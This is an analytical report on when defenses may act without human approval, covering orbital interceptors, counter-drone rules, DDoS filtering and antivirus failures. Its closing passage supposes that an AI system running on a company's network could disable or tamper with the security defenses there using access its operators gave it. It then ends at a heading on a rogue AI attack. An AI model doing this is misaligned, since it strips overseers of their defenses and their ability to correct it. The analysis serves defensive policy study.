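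The number of tracks doesn't settle who should authorize the change. Gopalaswamy and Dant want people to write the rules and practice with them long before they are needed, much as Aegis crews do. They found no such rules among the contracts awarded so far, which bought interceptors, satellites and launches. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may also require more scrutiny here, because its main exemption is for local defense, which probably doesn't include defending a continent.

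### Why interceptors in orbit leave no time to ask

The case for pre-delegation is strongest for space-based interceptors, because they have to hit a missile while its engines are still burning. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) calculates how many interceptors this would take. Its key variable is the release time, which runs from the missile's launch until an interceptor starts toward it. This includes the time for detection, tracking, communication and any human decision.

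If a missile burns for *b* seconds and the release time is *r*, an interceptor of speed *v* can reach missiles up to *v*(*b* − *r*) away. The defender needs enough interceptors to keep one within that distance at all times. To cover everything up to latitude *L* against *m* missiles launched together from a small area, the number is about

*N* = 4*R*² sin *L* × *m* / [*v*(*b* − *r*)]²

where *R* is the radius of the earth. The next table applies this to four missiles from one North Korean base. It assumes interceptors that fly at 4 kilometers a second and missiles that burn for 100 seconds, which is faster than North Korea can necessarily manage today.

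| Release time | Time left to reach the missile | Reach | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 85 s | 340 km | 3,800 |
| 30 s | 70 s | 280 km | 5,600 |
| 45 s | 55 s | 220 km | 9,100 |
| 60 s | 40 s | 160 km | 17,300 |

Even 45 seconds may leave no time for a decision. A 2003 study by the American Physical Society allowed 30 seconds for a solid-fuel missile to climb above the clouds, where satellites could see it, and 15 more to work out where it was heading. If a commander then took another 15 seconds, about as long as a destroyer captain has, the constellation would need some 8,100 more interceptors. At $1.3 million each, which Stein and colleagues consider unrealistically low, the extra interceptors would cost over $10 billion, not counting the cost of launching them.

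They estimate that China's silo-based missiles may burn for about 190 seconds. Against those, the same extra 15 seconds would enlarge the constellation by only 24 percent, compared with 89 percent in the example. The faster an attacker's missiles burn, the more the defender must enlarge the constellation to give humans time to decide. A real constellation would need more interceptors in every case, because the model assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly and that the defender fires only one at each missile.

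The constellation in CBO's estimate has 7,800 satellites for engaging ten ICBMs, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Stein and colleagues infer from their own modeling that CBO assumed a release time of around 15 seconds, which they say would leave "functionally no decision time". If they are right, the $1.2 trillion estimate does not include the cost of giving a person time to decide.

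### What a false launch warning could set off

A system that reacts within 15 seconds might also attack a rocket carrying a satellite, or a sounding rocket, which carries scientific instruments on a short flight into space. Burning engines are easy to see, but at first a missile's plume can look much like a peaceful rocket's. Suppose other countries launch 100 rockets a year within the constellation's reach and the computer mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. The constellation would then fire at a peaceful rocket about once every ten years. Nobody has fired an ICBM at the United States, so every alarm over many decades could be false.

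The designers could exclude announced launches from known sites. That would prevent many mistakes, but an attacker could try to pass off a missile as an announced launch, much as a missile could approach an Aegis ship through its corridor for returning aircraft. Stein and colleagues suggest that China could also run down an automatic system's supply of interceptors by regularly launching cheap rockets that look like missiles.

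Shooting down another nuclear power's rocket would be much more dangerous than wasting a Tamir interceptor on a rocket headed for a field. The other government would see American weapons attack without warning over or near its territory, and might wonder whether the United States was trying to disable its missiles before a larger attack. A false warning could also make the whole system more automatic, exposing everything it tracked afterward to automatic fire just when both sides were alarmed.

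Missile defense could also have the opposite effect. Guetlein told senators that Golden Dome would "expand decision space" for American leaders. A president who trusts the defense has less reason to retaliate before confirming that an attack is real. This is a good argument for defending against a few missiles, provided the decision to intercept stays separate from the decision to strike back, but it is less convincing for a constellation that can start a crisis by firing at the wrong rocket.

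### Turrets and interceptor drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is already using automation over a wide area, though mostly in small steps. By October 4, 2026, it had deployed at least 12 robotic machine-gun turrets in Kyiv and planned eight more in the surrounding region, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). Radar tracks a drone while machine vision calculates its path, and the gun fires a burst ahead of it. The air force says the turrets have shot down jet-powered drones.

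These turrets are point defenses within a wider network. They stand near power plants, bridges and other likely targets, where attacking drones fly low and may slow down to aim. Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners after the 2022 invasion, which makes it much less likely that a turret will mistake an airliner for a target. Wreckage still falls on the city, and officials warn residents to stay away from windows. It is unclear whether an operator approves each burst.

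Other Ukrainian systems still require a person to take part in the interception. WIY Drones has an interceptor drone that takes off and flies toward its target automatically. Its pilot then confirms the target and detonates the warhead by hand, LB.ua reports. The company has tested automatic detonation internally and wants the operator only to choose the target and supervise.

The Dutch company Intelic tested a more connected system in late September. Its software combined data from several radars and cameras and identified a target as hostile, and a reconnaissance drone then checked this with image recognition. A person decided to launch the interceptor, though Intelic's founder said the process could run without human involvement, according to LB.ua. An Intelic engineer said that people in Ukraine can spend several minutes communicating between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down.

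Software can remove most of that delay while a person still approves the launch. A drone flying at 140 meters a second covers 25 kilometers in three minutes. If software delivers the track immediately and an operator takes ten seconds to approve the launch, the drone covers only 1.4 kilometers. The companies' tests suggest that automating the messages between crews may bring most of the benefit, with much less risk than automating the decision to fire, though the companies are describing their own products.

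### Applying the six conditions

| Condition | Turrets in Kyiv | Ground-based network across the US | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to act | Yes, against fast drones | Only near the target or in a large raid | Yes |
| Recognizable threat | Mostly, with few airliners nearby | Difficult among airliners and decoys | Visible, but similar to peaceful rockets |
| Material target | Yes | Yes, but an airliner carries people | Yes, but some rockets carry crews |
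| Limited place and period | Limited place, during raids | No | No |
| Tolerable cost of error | Falling debris, but less than from a drone that hits | An airliner in the worst case | A crisis between nuclear powers |
| A human can stop it | Between bursts, if someone is watching | Often | For a minute or two at most |

A ground-based national network could use several settings at once, as an Aegis ship does, and so avoid the single nationwide rule that makes it look worst. It could allow automatic fire only within a few kilometers of a particular base during an attack, while people approve every other engagement. The network would then supply better tracks to many separate point defenses. Interceptors in orbit can't work this way, because they constantly move over different countries and have to act far from whatever they protect.

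## Protecting civilian sites from drones

An airport, a power station or a data center is small enough for point defense to cover. But most drones near such a site belong to hobbyists or businesses, and people are often below them, so the defender has to find out whether a drone is dangerous and then stop it without hurting anyone on the ground.

Software makes both tasks harder. A defender can listen to or jam the radio link between an ordinary small drone and its pilot, but a drone that steers itself may not need a link. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, although it relied on a map that people had drawn.

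### Telling a drone from a bird

A radar's range grows with the fourth root of the strength of the echo. If a small drone reflects one ten-thousandth as much as an airliner, a radar that detects the airliner at 100 kilometers detects the drone at

100 × (1/10,000)^¼ = 10 kilometers

Radar needs a clear view of a drone, and in a city buildings get in the way. A large bird also returns an echo similar to a drone's and flies at a similar speed, perhaps 15 meters a second. Phalanx can ignore objects that slow, but a radar looking for drones can't. Some radars distinguish drones from birds by the flicker that spinning propellers add to the echo, since beating wings produce a different pattern. The flicker doesn't show whether a drone belongs to an attacker or a photographer, since both may use the same model.

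A camera can show whether a drone is carrying something, but it has to be pointed at the drone. If the camera has 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a drone half a meter wide and one kilometer away spans about two of them. Zooming in to a two-degree view raises that to almost 60 pixels, but the camera then sees only a thirtieth of the width, so a radar usually has to direct it. Microphones can pick up propellers from a few hundred meters away, or less in traffic.

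Radio receivers often give the most useful information, because they can identify a drone's model and sometimes locate its pilot, whom the police can question. But they can't detect a drone that isn't transmitting, so the defender has to rely on radar, cameras and microphones.

In the United States, private companies also face the fewest restrictions on using those sensors. The special rules for counter-drone work in the Code of Federal Regulations (2026) do not cover them, though a radar may still need a license to transmit. Listening to a drone's signals can violate federal wiretap law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

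Each kind of sensor makes different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them. Denmark's defense ministry has ordered software that uses AI to merge sensor data and flag possible threats, the Danish outlet Krigeren reports. The military will be able to share the result with the police. The US Army was looking for similar help two years earlier. *For Replicator 2, Army wants AI-enabled counter-drone tech* (Albon 2024) quotes the Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, as saying that the Army could do better at "figuring out what to do" between detecting a drone and stopping it.

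Slow drones leave some time for this. A drone flying at 15 meters a second takes 100 seconds to cover 1.5 kilometers, far longer than a destroyer captain has against a ballistic missile. A jet-powered attack drone flying at 140 meters a second covers the same distance in about 11 seconds.

### Ways to stop a drone

Jamming drowns out the signals a drone uses for control, video or positioning. A drone that loses its link may hover, land, fly home or carry on, depending on its programming. Takeover equipment instead sends commands that the drone accepts as its pilot's, so the defender can land it somewhere safe. The other methods in the table are physical. The ranges are rough because they vary with the model, the weather and the surroundings.

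| Method | Usual range | Danger to people nearby | Works on a drone without a radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Hundreds of meters to a few kilometers | The drone may crash; other radio users may lose service | Mostly no |
| Takeover | Hundreds of meters to a few kilometers | Low if the drone lands under control | No |
| Net | Tens of meters from the ground, farther from another drone | Low if a parachute or the other drone holds the weight | Yes |
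| Interceptor drone that rams | Several kilometers | Wreckage of both drones | Yes |
| Gun | One to two kilometers | Wreckage, plus bullets or fragments | Yes |
| Laser | Up to a few kilometers in clear air | Wreckage; the beam can endanger aircraft beyond the target | Yes |

Jamming satellite navigation may still throw a self-steering drone off course if it depends on those signals, but passing aircraft use them too. Against a drone without a link, the defender therefore loses takeover, which is the gentlest method, and most of the benefit of jamming. Nets are fairly safe but have a short range. The other physical methods drop wreckage. Ignoring air resistance, a two-kilogram drone that falls 100 meters hits the ground with

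2 × 9.81 × 100 ≈ 2,000 joules

of energy, as if someone had dropped it from the roof of a 30-story building. If it carries a bomb, that may fall intact as well.

A laser avoids the problem of stray bullets, but it can engage only one target at a time and must stay on it for several seconds, as Gopalaswamy and Dant point out. If each drone takes five seconds, ten drones take at least 50 seconds, so a person or a rule has to determine which to stop first.

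Jamming a drone can also disrupt phones, emergency radios and other equipment that use nearby frequencies. In August 2026 CTIA, the US wireless industry's association, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, to reconsider its approval of police jamming. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA wants explicit protection for lawful users and at least a closely monitored pilot program first. CTIA has a stake in the outcome, but its request is reasonable, because a jammer that blocks an emergency call while stopping a harmless drone could do more damage than the drone.

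### Who may act in the United States

In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the base detected the drones but could not establish their intent, and that nobody had the authority to act, problems that a faster weapon would not have solved.

Two years later the Pentagon replaced about ten older memos with a single policy. Its fact sheet, the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, says that base commanders may now act beyond the fence line and may treat unauthorized surveillance as a threat. The Pentagon deliberately left out detailed engagement criteria to give commanders more discretion. The policy largely settles who could act at Langley, but a commander still has to work out what an unknown drone is doing.

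Civilian sites depend on other agencies to disable drones in flight. For years, only a few federal departments could legally do so. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on December 18, 2025, extended that power to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. The federal rule implementing it took effect on July 1, 2026.

The rule provides for two certificates. Officers with the lower one may detect and track drones and warn their pilots. Its training takes about an hour online, according to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority*. To jam, seize or destroy a drone, an officer normally needs a two-week course at an FBI center in Alabama. By July 1, the center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. The government expects about 150 agencies to reach the higher level within two years.

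An agency must normally announce an operation 30 days ahead and submit a plan seven days ahead, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). A fixed site such as a power station can have a standing plan for up to a year. If a drone poses an imminent risk to human life, certified officers may act first and notify the government within two hours. They must also normally tell air traffic control within five minutes of activating a system to stop a drone.

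This law gives the owner of a power station or data center no authority to stop drones. A security contractor may maintain the police's equipment but may not operate it against a drone. The FBI must record how often owners asked for protection and how often the police could not provide it, then advise Congress on whether owners should have authority of their own.

Part of the police's authority is also legally contested. Federal law forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio communications. FCC staff concluded that police working within the new federal program share the federal government's immunity from that law, and granted them temporary permission to transmit for 180 days. CTIA replies that Congress could have exempted the police but did not. If CTIA prevails, the police may lose much of their ability to jam and be left with more hazardous methods. According to the FCC (2026),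 the police powers themselves expire on December 31, 2031, unless Congress extends them.

Europe has no single counterpart to this law, because each country is mainly responsible for its own policing and national security. Denmark's new software should help the military and police work from the same information until someone decides on a response, but it does not give either of them legal authority.

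### Mistaken targets near El Paso

In February 2026, US border agents near El Paso, Texas, used a Pentagon laser against what they believed was a Mexican drug cartel's drone. An official told NPR that they had shot it down (Michigan Public, 2026). But a source in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) said the object was a balloon, and the New York Times' sources called it a "party balloon", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) instead reports that the laser hit nothing.

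Late on February 10, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, then lifted it within hours. Officials told reporters the agency was worried about the laser's risk to air traffic. According to DW, the FAA had planned to discuss this with the Pentagon on February 20, but the Army went ahead without the agency's approval.

Two weeks later, members of Congress said that the military had used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to Customs and Border Protection, whose agents had fired the first time. The FAA closed more airspace. Bloomberg's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn't Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026) describes the shot as a mistake. Apparently the military either didn't know the drone was there or didn't recognize it, although both agencies were working on the same border.

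In April the FAA and the Pentagon finished a safety assessment and found that the laser did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft" with proper controls in place (FAA, 2026). The finding addresses the danger to airliners near the beam, but is much less informative about whether operators can tell a cartel's drone from a balloon or a colleague's drone. Misidentification was the problem in at least one of the two incidents.

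### Whether police may use automatic mode

The July rule effectively bars police from using automatic mode. Before police jam or shoot at a drone, a certified officer must judge in real time that this particular drone poses a current risk. A history of drone flights at the same place is not enough. The officer who gives the command to the equipment must also be certified, even if another certified officer is supervising. Commanders may order the officer to hold fire, but they can't order a shot that the officer considers unjustified.

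Police chiefs can approve an operation in advance, but an officer has to assess a drone before anyone decides to stop it. Aegis is nearly the reverse, because its captains can approve a class of targets months before any of them appears. Software can still help the officer by monitoring the sensors, ranking the tracks and pointing the camera.

The officer must also choose the least disruptive method that works and weigh the risks of falling wreckage, disrupted communications and harm to aviation. If stopping the drone would create a greater risk than the drone does, the officer must not act. That judgment depends on who is below the drone at that moment, which a speed or altitude limit doesn't capture.

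Federal agencies work under separate rules. A staffed military base in the United States might qualify for the Pentagon directive's exemption for local defense if an attack were fast or large enough. The fact sheet on the new base policy doesn't mention automatic mode, and its emphasis on commanders' discretion suggests that a person will usually decide whether to act against a drone.

### Data centers in a war

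Civilian sites can also face military drones. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO fighter jets shot down some of them. Long-range drones like these can threaten any site along their route, so a site's protection depends first on the country's area defense.

In early March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, and its strikes also hit airports, ports and residential areas. Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026) reports that a data center in the Emirates temporarily lost power after the impact caused sparks and a fire. Water used to fight fires caused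 further damage in some places, according to TechRepublic's *AWS Data Centers Hit* (2026).

The outages affected banking and payments. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that the cloud consists of buildings with addresses. Because these buildings can't move, a drone can find them without a pilot, so a defense that relies on jamming the pilot's signals could fail.

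Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* describes a reported strike on Amazon's site in Bahrain that followed the first strikes and came one day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies in the region.

Automatic fire is easier to justify when the authorities have closed the sky to civilian aircraft, as in Kyiv. But firing a gun beside a data center in a city would still drop wreckage and fragments on the streets.

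Unlike an airport, a data center can also move its work elsewhere. Amazon helped customers shift services to other regions while it repaired the damage. If a customer already keeps a working copy in another region, a radar warning could trigger the switch automatically. A false alarm would cost some money and might briefly interrupt the service, but no weapon would be fired. Switching regions protects the service but not the people in the building, who need a warning and shelter.

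### The six conditions in a city

Of the conditions for automatic point defense, a recognizable threat is the one most clearly missing in a city. By June 20, nine days after the 2026 World Cup began, US authorities had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace at the tournament's American venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). A hobbyist's drone and an attacker's can look the same on radar, and attacks are so rare that even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms.

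Whether those mistakes are tolerable depends on how the defender stops the drone. Suppose, for illustration, that one incursion in 10,000 is an attack that would kill five people, and that wreckage from a drone shot down over a crowd kills someone once in 100 times. Shooting down all 10,000 drones would kill about 100 people to save five. If officers could rule out 95 percent of the harmless drones, they would shoot down about 500, and the wreckage would kill about five people, as many as the shooting saved. Shooting would save lives on average only if they could rule out more than 95 percent.

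A safer method of stopping drones changes the result as much as better identification does. If catching a drone in a net killed someone once in 2,000 times, the defender would break even without ruling out any drones. A gun over a stadium therefore fails the condition that errors be tolerable, while a net might meet it. A laser near an airport would need aviation controls like those the FAA and the Pentagon agreed on.

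Defenders are also often not under the time pressure that justifies automatic fire, since a person may have a minute or more to look at a slow drone. Fast drones and large groups are exceptions. The remaining conditions are easier to meet. Small drones carry nobody, though the system could mistake a helicopter for one, and a police plan covers a named place for a limited period. An officer can switch off a jammer or hold back the next shot, but can't stop a drone that is already falling.

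A fenced power station far from any houses comes closer to meeting all six. Wreckage would fall mostly on the company's own land, and a mistaken capture would usually mean only the loss of someone's drone. If several drones approached at once, automatic nets could be reasonable there, as long as the system was set up to ignore the company's own inspection drones and had some way to avoid helicopters. But the July rule has no exception for such places, and a local police force that wants to protect one needs a certified officer on duty.

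## Automatic blocking of network floods and malware

Attackers also target data centers through their network connections, where no officer has to assess each threat. Security companies routinely let computers block hostile traffic and malicious software using criteria that people set beforehand. This is pre-delegation, much as on an Aegis ship, except that the computer discards data or quarantines a file instead of launching a missile.

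The closest counterpart to a missile raid is the distributed denial-of-service attack (DDoS), in which many machines flood a website or network with traffic until it can't serve its real users. The machines usually belong to people who don't know that an attacker controls them. Cloudflare is an American company whose network protects more than a fifth of the web. Its *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* (2026) estimates that the Aisuru-Kimwolf botnet, a group of such hijacked machines, has one to four million devices, mostly Android televisions.

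### How a provider filters a flood

Data crosses the internet in small units called packets, each with a header that contains the sender's address, the destination and some technical settings. According to Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works*, the company's servers sample arriving traffic and analyze the samples separately, so the analysis doesn't slow anything down. For websites, the samples also include details of visitors' requests and the error codes the customer's own server sends back. A jump in those errors suggests the server is having trouble.

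The software then checks the samples against a set of rules for signs of an attack, such as known attack tools, packets that violate a protocol or unusually heavy traffic. When traffic matches a rule, the software looks for a fingerprint, a combination of features that the attack packets share and ordinary packets mostly lack. It tries many combinations to find one that blocks most of the attack while sparing legitimate traffic, according to SecurityBrief UK. The sender's address is a useful feature if the flood comes from a few machines, but not if it comes from a million.

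Suppose a server can handle 50,000 packets a second and normally receives 10,000, and an attacker starts sending it another 990,000 a second. A broad fingerprint, based only on protocol and destination port, matches 99 percent of the attack packets but also 40 percent of the ordinary ones. A narrow fingerprint, which also requires a certain packet length, matches 97 percent of the attack packets and 0.1 percent of the ordinary ones.

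| Fingerprint | Attack packets let through | Ordinary packets lost | Total reaching the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 9,900 a second | 4,000 a second | 15,900 a second |
| Narrow | 29,700 a second | 10 a second | 39,690 a second |

Both filters keep the server running, so the narrow one is better because it blocks fewer real users. If the attack were twice as large, the narrow filter would let through more traffic than the server can handle, and only the broad one would work. A larger flood can therefore force the defender to turn away more real users.

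Once enough packets match a fingerprint, the software turns it into a filter that discards them. Servers in the same data center share fingerprints, and the system installs each filter wherever on Cloudflare's network it can stop the traffic most efficiently. The filter expires shortly after the matching traffic ends, so nobody has to remove it manually.

Cloudflare runs a detector on every server, and each one can act without input from a central computer (Cloudflare, 2026). A central system also combines samples from all the data centers to find attacks spread across the world. This is a little like having a Phalanx on every ship and an area defense covering the whole fleet.

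Cloudflare's engineers approve less in advance than the crew of an Aegis ship, who write the rule that triggers a launch. The engineers write the method the computer uses to make its filters, and normally nobody sees a particular filter before it takes effect. Rules written months ahead would not keep up with the attackers. In its report on the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) says that attacks that bounce traffic off one type of directory server grew 580 percent in one quarter and fell 99.5 percent in the next.

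### What a flood can and cannot hide

A flood has to be large to do damage, just as a missile has to approach its target. If the servers sample one packet in 10,000, an attack of a million packets a second still yields 100 samples every second. An attacker can send fewer packets, but then the server may be able to handle them.

The attacker can also vary the packets at random so that they share no fingerprint. For this case, Cloudflare's *FAQ* describes a second system, available to some customers, which checks whether each packet belongs to a properly opened connection. A few attacks need hardly any traffic. In one, the attacker opens many connections and sends each request so slowly that it never finishes, which ties up the server. Cloudflare's servers receive each request first and pass it on to the customer's server only once it is complete, so the unfinished requests never get through.

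It is harder to tell an attack from sudden popularity. When concert tickets go on sale, thousands of people may load the same page in the same second, and for a while they can look like a flood. Similarly, a friendly jet returning to its carrier low and fast can look like an attack.

### How long an attack lasts

The largest attack in Cloudflare's reports reached 31.4 terabits (trillion bits) a second and lasted 35 seconds. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) dates it to November 2025, which fits Cloudflare's statement that it came weeks before a campaign that began on December 19. The record had been 7.3 terabits a second that May, according to Yoachimik's *Defending the Internet* (2025), and a 40-second attack then raised it to 22.2, according to SecurityWeek's *Record-Breaking DDoS Attack Peaks at 22 Tbps and 10 Bpps*. The record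 more than quadrupled in about six months. Cloudflare's reports on the first nine months of 2026 mention no larger attack.

Cloudflare says it needs up to three seconds on average to detect and block an attack. At that speed, it would block the last 32 seconds of the 35-second record attack. Its report on the first half of 2026 concludes that there is "no practical window for human intervention", because the attack is over by the time an alert reaches an analyst (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare has an interest in this conclusion because it sells automatic protection, but the durations mostly support it. In the third quarter, 96 percent of attacks on the network layer, which carries packets between machines, ended in under ten minutes. An analyst who took five minutes to study the traffic and write a filter would finish after the record attack had ended, and too late for many others.

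A person who was already watching could approve a filter within seconds, as a destroyer captain approves a shot. But Cloudflare blocked about 8,226 of these attacks an hour in that quarter. Approving them would keep 23 people busy around the clock if each took ten seconds, and nearly 700 if each took five minutes. A large company could afford 23 people, but as with Phalanx, their approval would add little if they had no more information than the computer.

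Early blocking matters even when a flood lasts only seconds, because connections that fail in that time can cause failures in other systems, and repairing everything can take hours or days. Some attacks last long enough for engineers to improve on the first filter. The longest attack that Cloudflare attributes to Mirai, a common type of botnet software, in that quarter ran for 49.7 hours.

Filters also don't run out the way interceptors do. The defender is limited by how much traffic its network can take in before discarding the bad part. Cloudflare says its network can handle 500 terabits a second, about 16 times the record attack. A small company with its own server has no such spare capacity, so a flood can fill its connection and take it offline before even a good filter can act.

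### Mistakes in filtering

Discarding a packet destroys nothing. With TCP, the protocol behind much of the web's traffic, the sender detects a missing packet and resends it. But if the filter discarded a legitimate packet by mistake, it will discard the second copy too, so the connection recovers only when the filter expires or someone changes it. In the meantime, a shop may lose sales, and people may die because they can't reach an emergency service.

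Cloudflare warns that its rules can mistake old or badly written programs for attackers and cause outages. It advises its largest customers to begin with a setting that only records what the rules would have blocked, then correct the rules and switch on blocking. Aegis crews do much the same when they run their doctrine with the weapons disabled. Cloudflare customers on cheaper plans don't have the record-only setting, so they start with blocking on and can make the rules less sensitive after something goes wrong.

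The software can also give a visitor a challenge instead of blocking it. The challenge is a test that a normal browser or a person passes easily but a simple attack program does not. A false alarm then only briefly delays most real visitors, so the defender can act on weaker evidence.

In early 2025, attackers launched about 13.5 million attacks in 18 days against Cloudflare and some of its customers. The company's systems blocked them automatically, and staff noticed the campaign only while preparing the quarterly report. Cloudflare presents this as proof of how well the system works, and it probably is as far as stopping attacks goes. But for those 18 days, nobody was supervising the system the way an Aegis crew does. People could have intervened, but they would have needed a customer complaint to know that they should.

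### How antivirus software recognizes malware

Software that protects individual computers has a harder task, because malicious programs, or malware, don't need to be large or numerous. The oldest method is to compare each file with signatures of known malware. A signature may be a hash, a short number calculated from the entire file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, so an attacker can evade this kind of signature with almost no effort. A signature can also be a short sequence of bytes from the malware. It still matches after small changes elsewhere in the file, but the same sequence may also occur in a harmless program.

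Behavioral rules block programs based on what they do. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. To catch it, a rule might stop any unfamiliar program that rewrites more than 100 documents in a minute and deletes their backup copies. The number is invented, but every such rule involves the same tradeoff. The victim may lose 100 documents before this rule stops the program, but lowering the limit to five would also stop many ordinary programs that convert or compress files.

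When a file matches a signature or a program breaks a rule, antivirus software can stop the program and quarantine the file by moving it where it can't run. An administrator can restore it later. Some products also disconnect the computer from the network so that the malware can't spread. The software can do all this without anyone's approval, and home users are rarely qualified to make these decisions.

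Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST measure how much malware each product blocks and how many harmless files it blocks by mistake. Even a low rate of mistakes can produce many false alarms, because harmless files are far more common than malware. Suppose a product blocks 99.5 percent of malware and one harmless file in 100,000. If a computer meets one malicious file for every 100,000 harmless ones, about half of the product's alarms are false. Blocking a harmless file is usually just a nuisance, but a few files are essential to every computer that has them.

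Attackers also have an advantage that missile designers lack, because they can buy the antivirus product, install it on their own machine and change their malware until the product no longer detects it. Each attempt takes a few seconds, and the defender never learns of it.

### Two updates that disabled their users' computers

On April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent out an update with a virus signature that also matched svchost.exe, a file Windows uses to run many of its basic services. On computers with one common version of Windows XP, the software treated the file as a virus and removed it from use. Many of these machines lost their network connection or restarted over and over. McAfee soon released a correction, but computers without a network connection couldn't download it, so technicians had to go from machine to machine to fix them.

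This was the same kind of false alarm as in 2003, when Patriot's computer misidentified a British plane as a missile. A quarantine is normally easy to reverse, unless it disables the computer needed to reverse it.

CrowdStrike, another security company, caused a much larger failure on July 19, 2024, without a false alarm. Its software runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can watch everything but an error can halt the whole machine. That morning the company distributed new data for recognizing suspicious behavior. The data referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing value from memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

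CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million computers by then, an average of about 109,000 a minute. These were less than one percent of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks owned some of them. As in 2010, people had to repair many of the computers by hand.

Human approval of each quarantine might have saved McAfee's customers, if the person had recognized the name of the file, but it would not have helped CrowdStrike's, because the program crashed before there was anything to approve. A slower release would have helped in both cases. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to one percent of the affected computers and watched them for an hour, it would have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The company has since promised to release such updates in stages. The delay leaves the other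 99 percent exposed to new malware for an extra hour, so it has to be short when an attack is already spreading.

### One rule on millions of machines

Wrongly blocking network traffic or quarantining a file usually does far less harm than wrongly firing a weapon, but the same mistake can occur in many places at once. Every customer of an antivirus product receives the same rules, so errors on their computers are not independent, whereas a badly written Aegis rule endangers aircraft near one ship.

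Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a one in 1,000 chance per day that their security software disables their computers. If every hospital wrote its own rules for the software, about one would fail on an average day, and its neighbors could take its patients. If they all used the same rules, the average number of failures would be the same, but all 1,000 would fail together about one day in 1,000, with no neighbor able to help. Missile defense has a similar weakness when all the interceptors share a design flaw, although that flaw lets attacks through instead of disabling what the system protects.

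So automatic blocking meets the conditions of time and tolerable error rather well for a single decision, but it can fail the condition of a bounded place. Cloudflare's filters meet that condition better than a global antivirus update does, because each filter matches a particular attack and soon expires. An error in the software that makes the filters would be much more dangerous than an error in one filter.

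### What the law allows a defender to do

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber systems, so neither its senior review nor its exemption for local defense applies to them. Military cyber operations have their own chain of authorization and remain subject to the law of war. Private companies get their authority to block traffic mainly from contracts and general law. A Cloudflare customer agrees to have its traffic filtered and can adjust the rules. European Union law lets internet access providers block traffic to protect their networks, but only for as long as necessary, which suits filters that expire automatically.

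Defenders are generally permitted to act only within their own networks. Computer crime laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbid breaking into someone else's machine, and an attack from that machine does not generally excuse doing so. This makes sense because the attacking machine is often a device, such as a television, whose owner has no part in the attack. A comparable boundary for C-RAM separates shooting down a mortar round from killing the person who fired it.

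Acting against the source is therefore mostly work for the police. In Operation PowerOFF in 2026, authorities from 21 countries took down 53 internet domains, carried out or obtained 25 search warrants and made four arrests, according to Cloudflare's report on the first half of the year. This work is slow but may reduce the number of attacks. Cloudflare suggests that police action against four large botnets early in 2026 helps explain why attacks above one terabit a second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. The timing only partly supports this, because these attacks rose more than sixfold in the second quarter before falling.

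### Intruders with valid passwords

The comparison with point defense works poorly for an intruder who has stolen an employee's password. A missile must fly toward the ship to hit it, but an intruder copying secret files can behave almost exactly like an employee doing ordinary work. The intruder sends no flood, may install no malware, and logs in with the correct password. The intruder then gives commands that the employee could have given, often through administrative tools that come with the computer.

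A defender can still look for unusual activity, such as a login from another country or at three in the morning. Suppose a company has 10,000 logins a day, and one login every 100 days comes from an intruder. An alarm that catches 90 percent of intruders and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of ordinary logins would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each intruder login.

Asking flagged employees for a second proof of identity would be acceptable, since it would happen only ten times a day across the whole company and take a few seconds each time. Locking their accounts automatically would be more disruptive, and disconnecting their departments would be absurd. But asking for a second proof won't stop an intruder who has stolen that too.

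A stolen administrator's password is worse still, because it may let an intruder switch off the security software, add an exception to its rules or delete the records that investigators would need. If the defender responds by locking out all administrators, nobody is left to repair the damage. A missile can't change the settings of the Phalanx that is about to shoot at it, but an AI system that a company runs on its own network might be able to tamper with the defenses there. It wouldn't have to steal a password, because its operators would have given it one.

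## How fast an attack by a rogue AI would unfold
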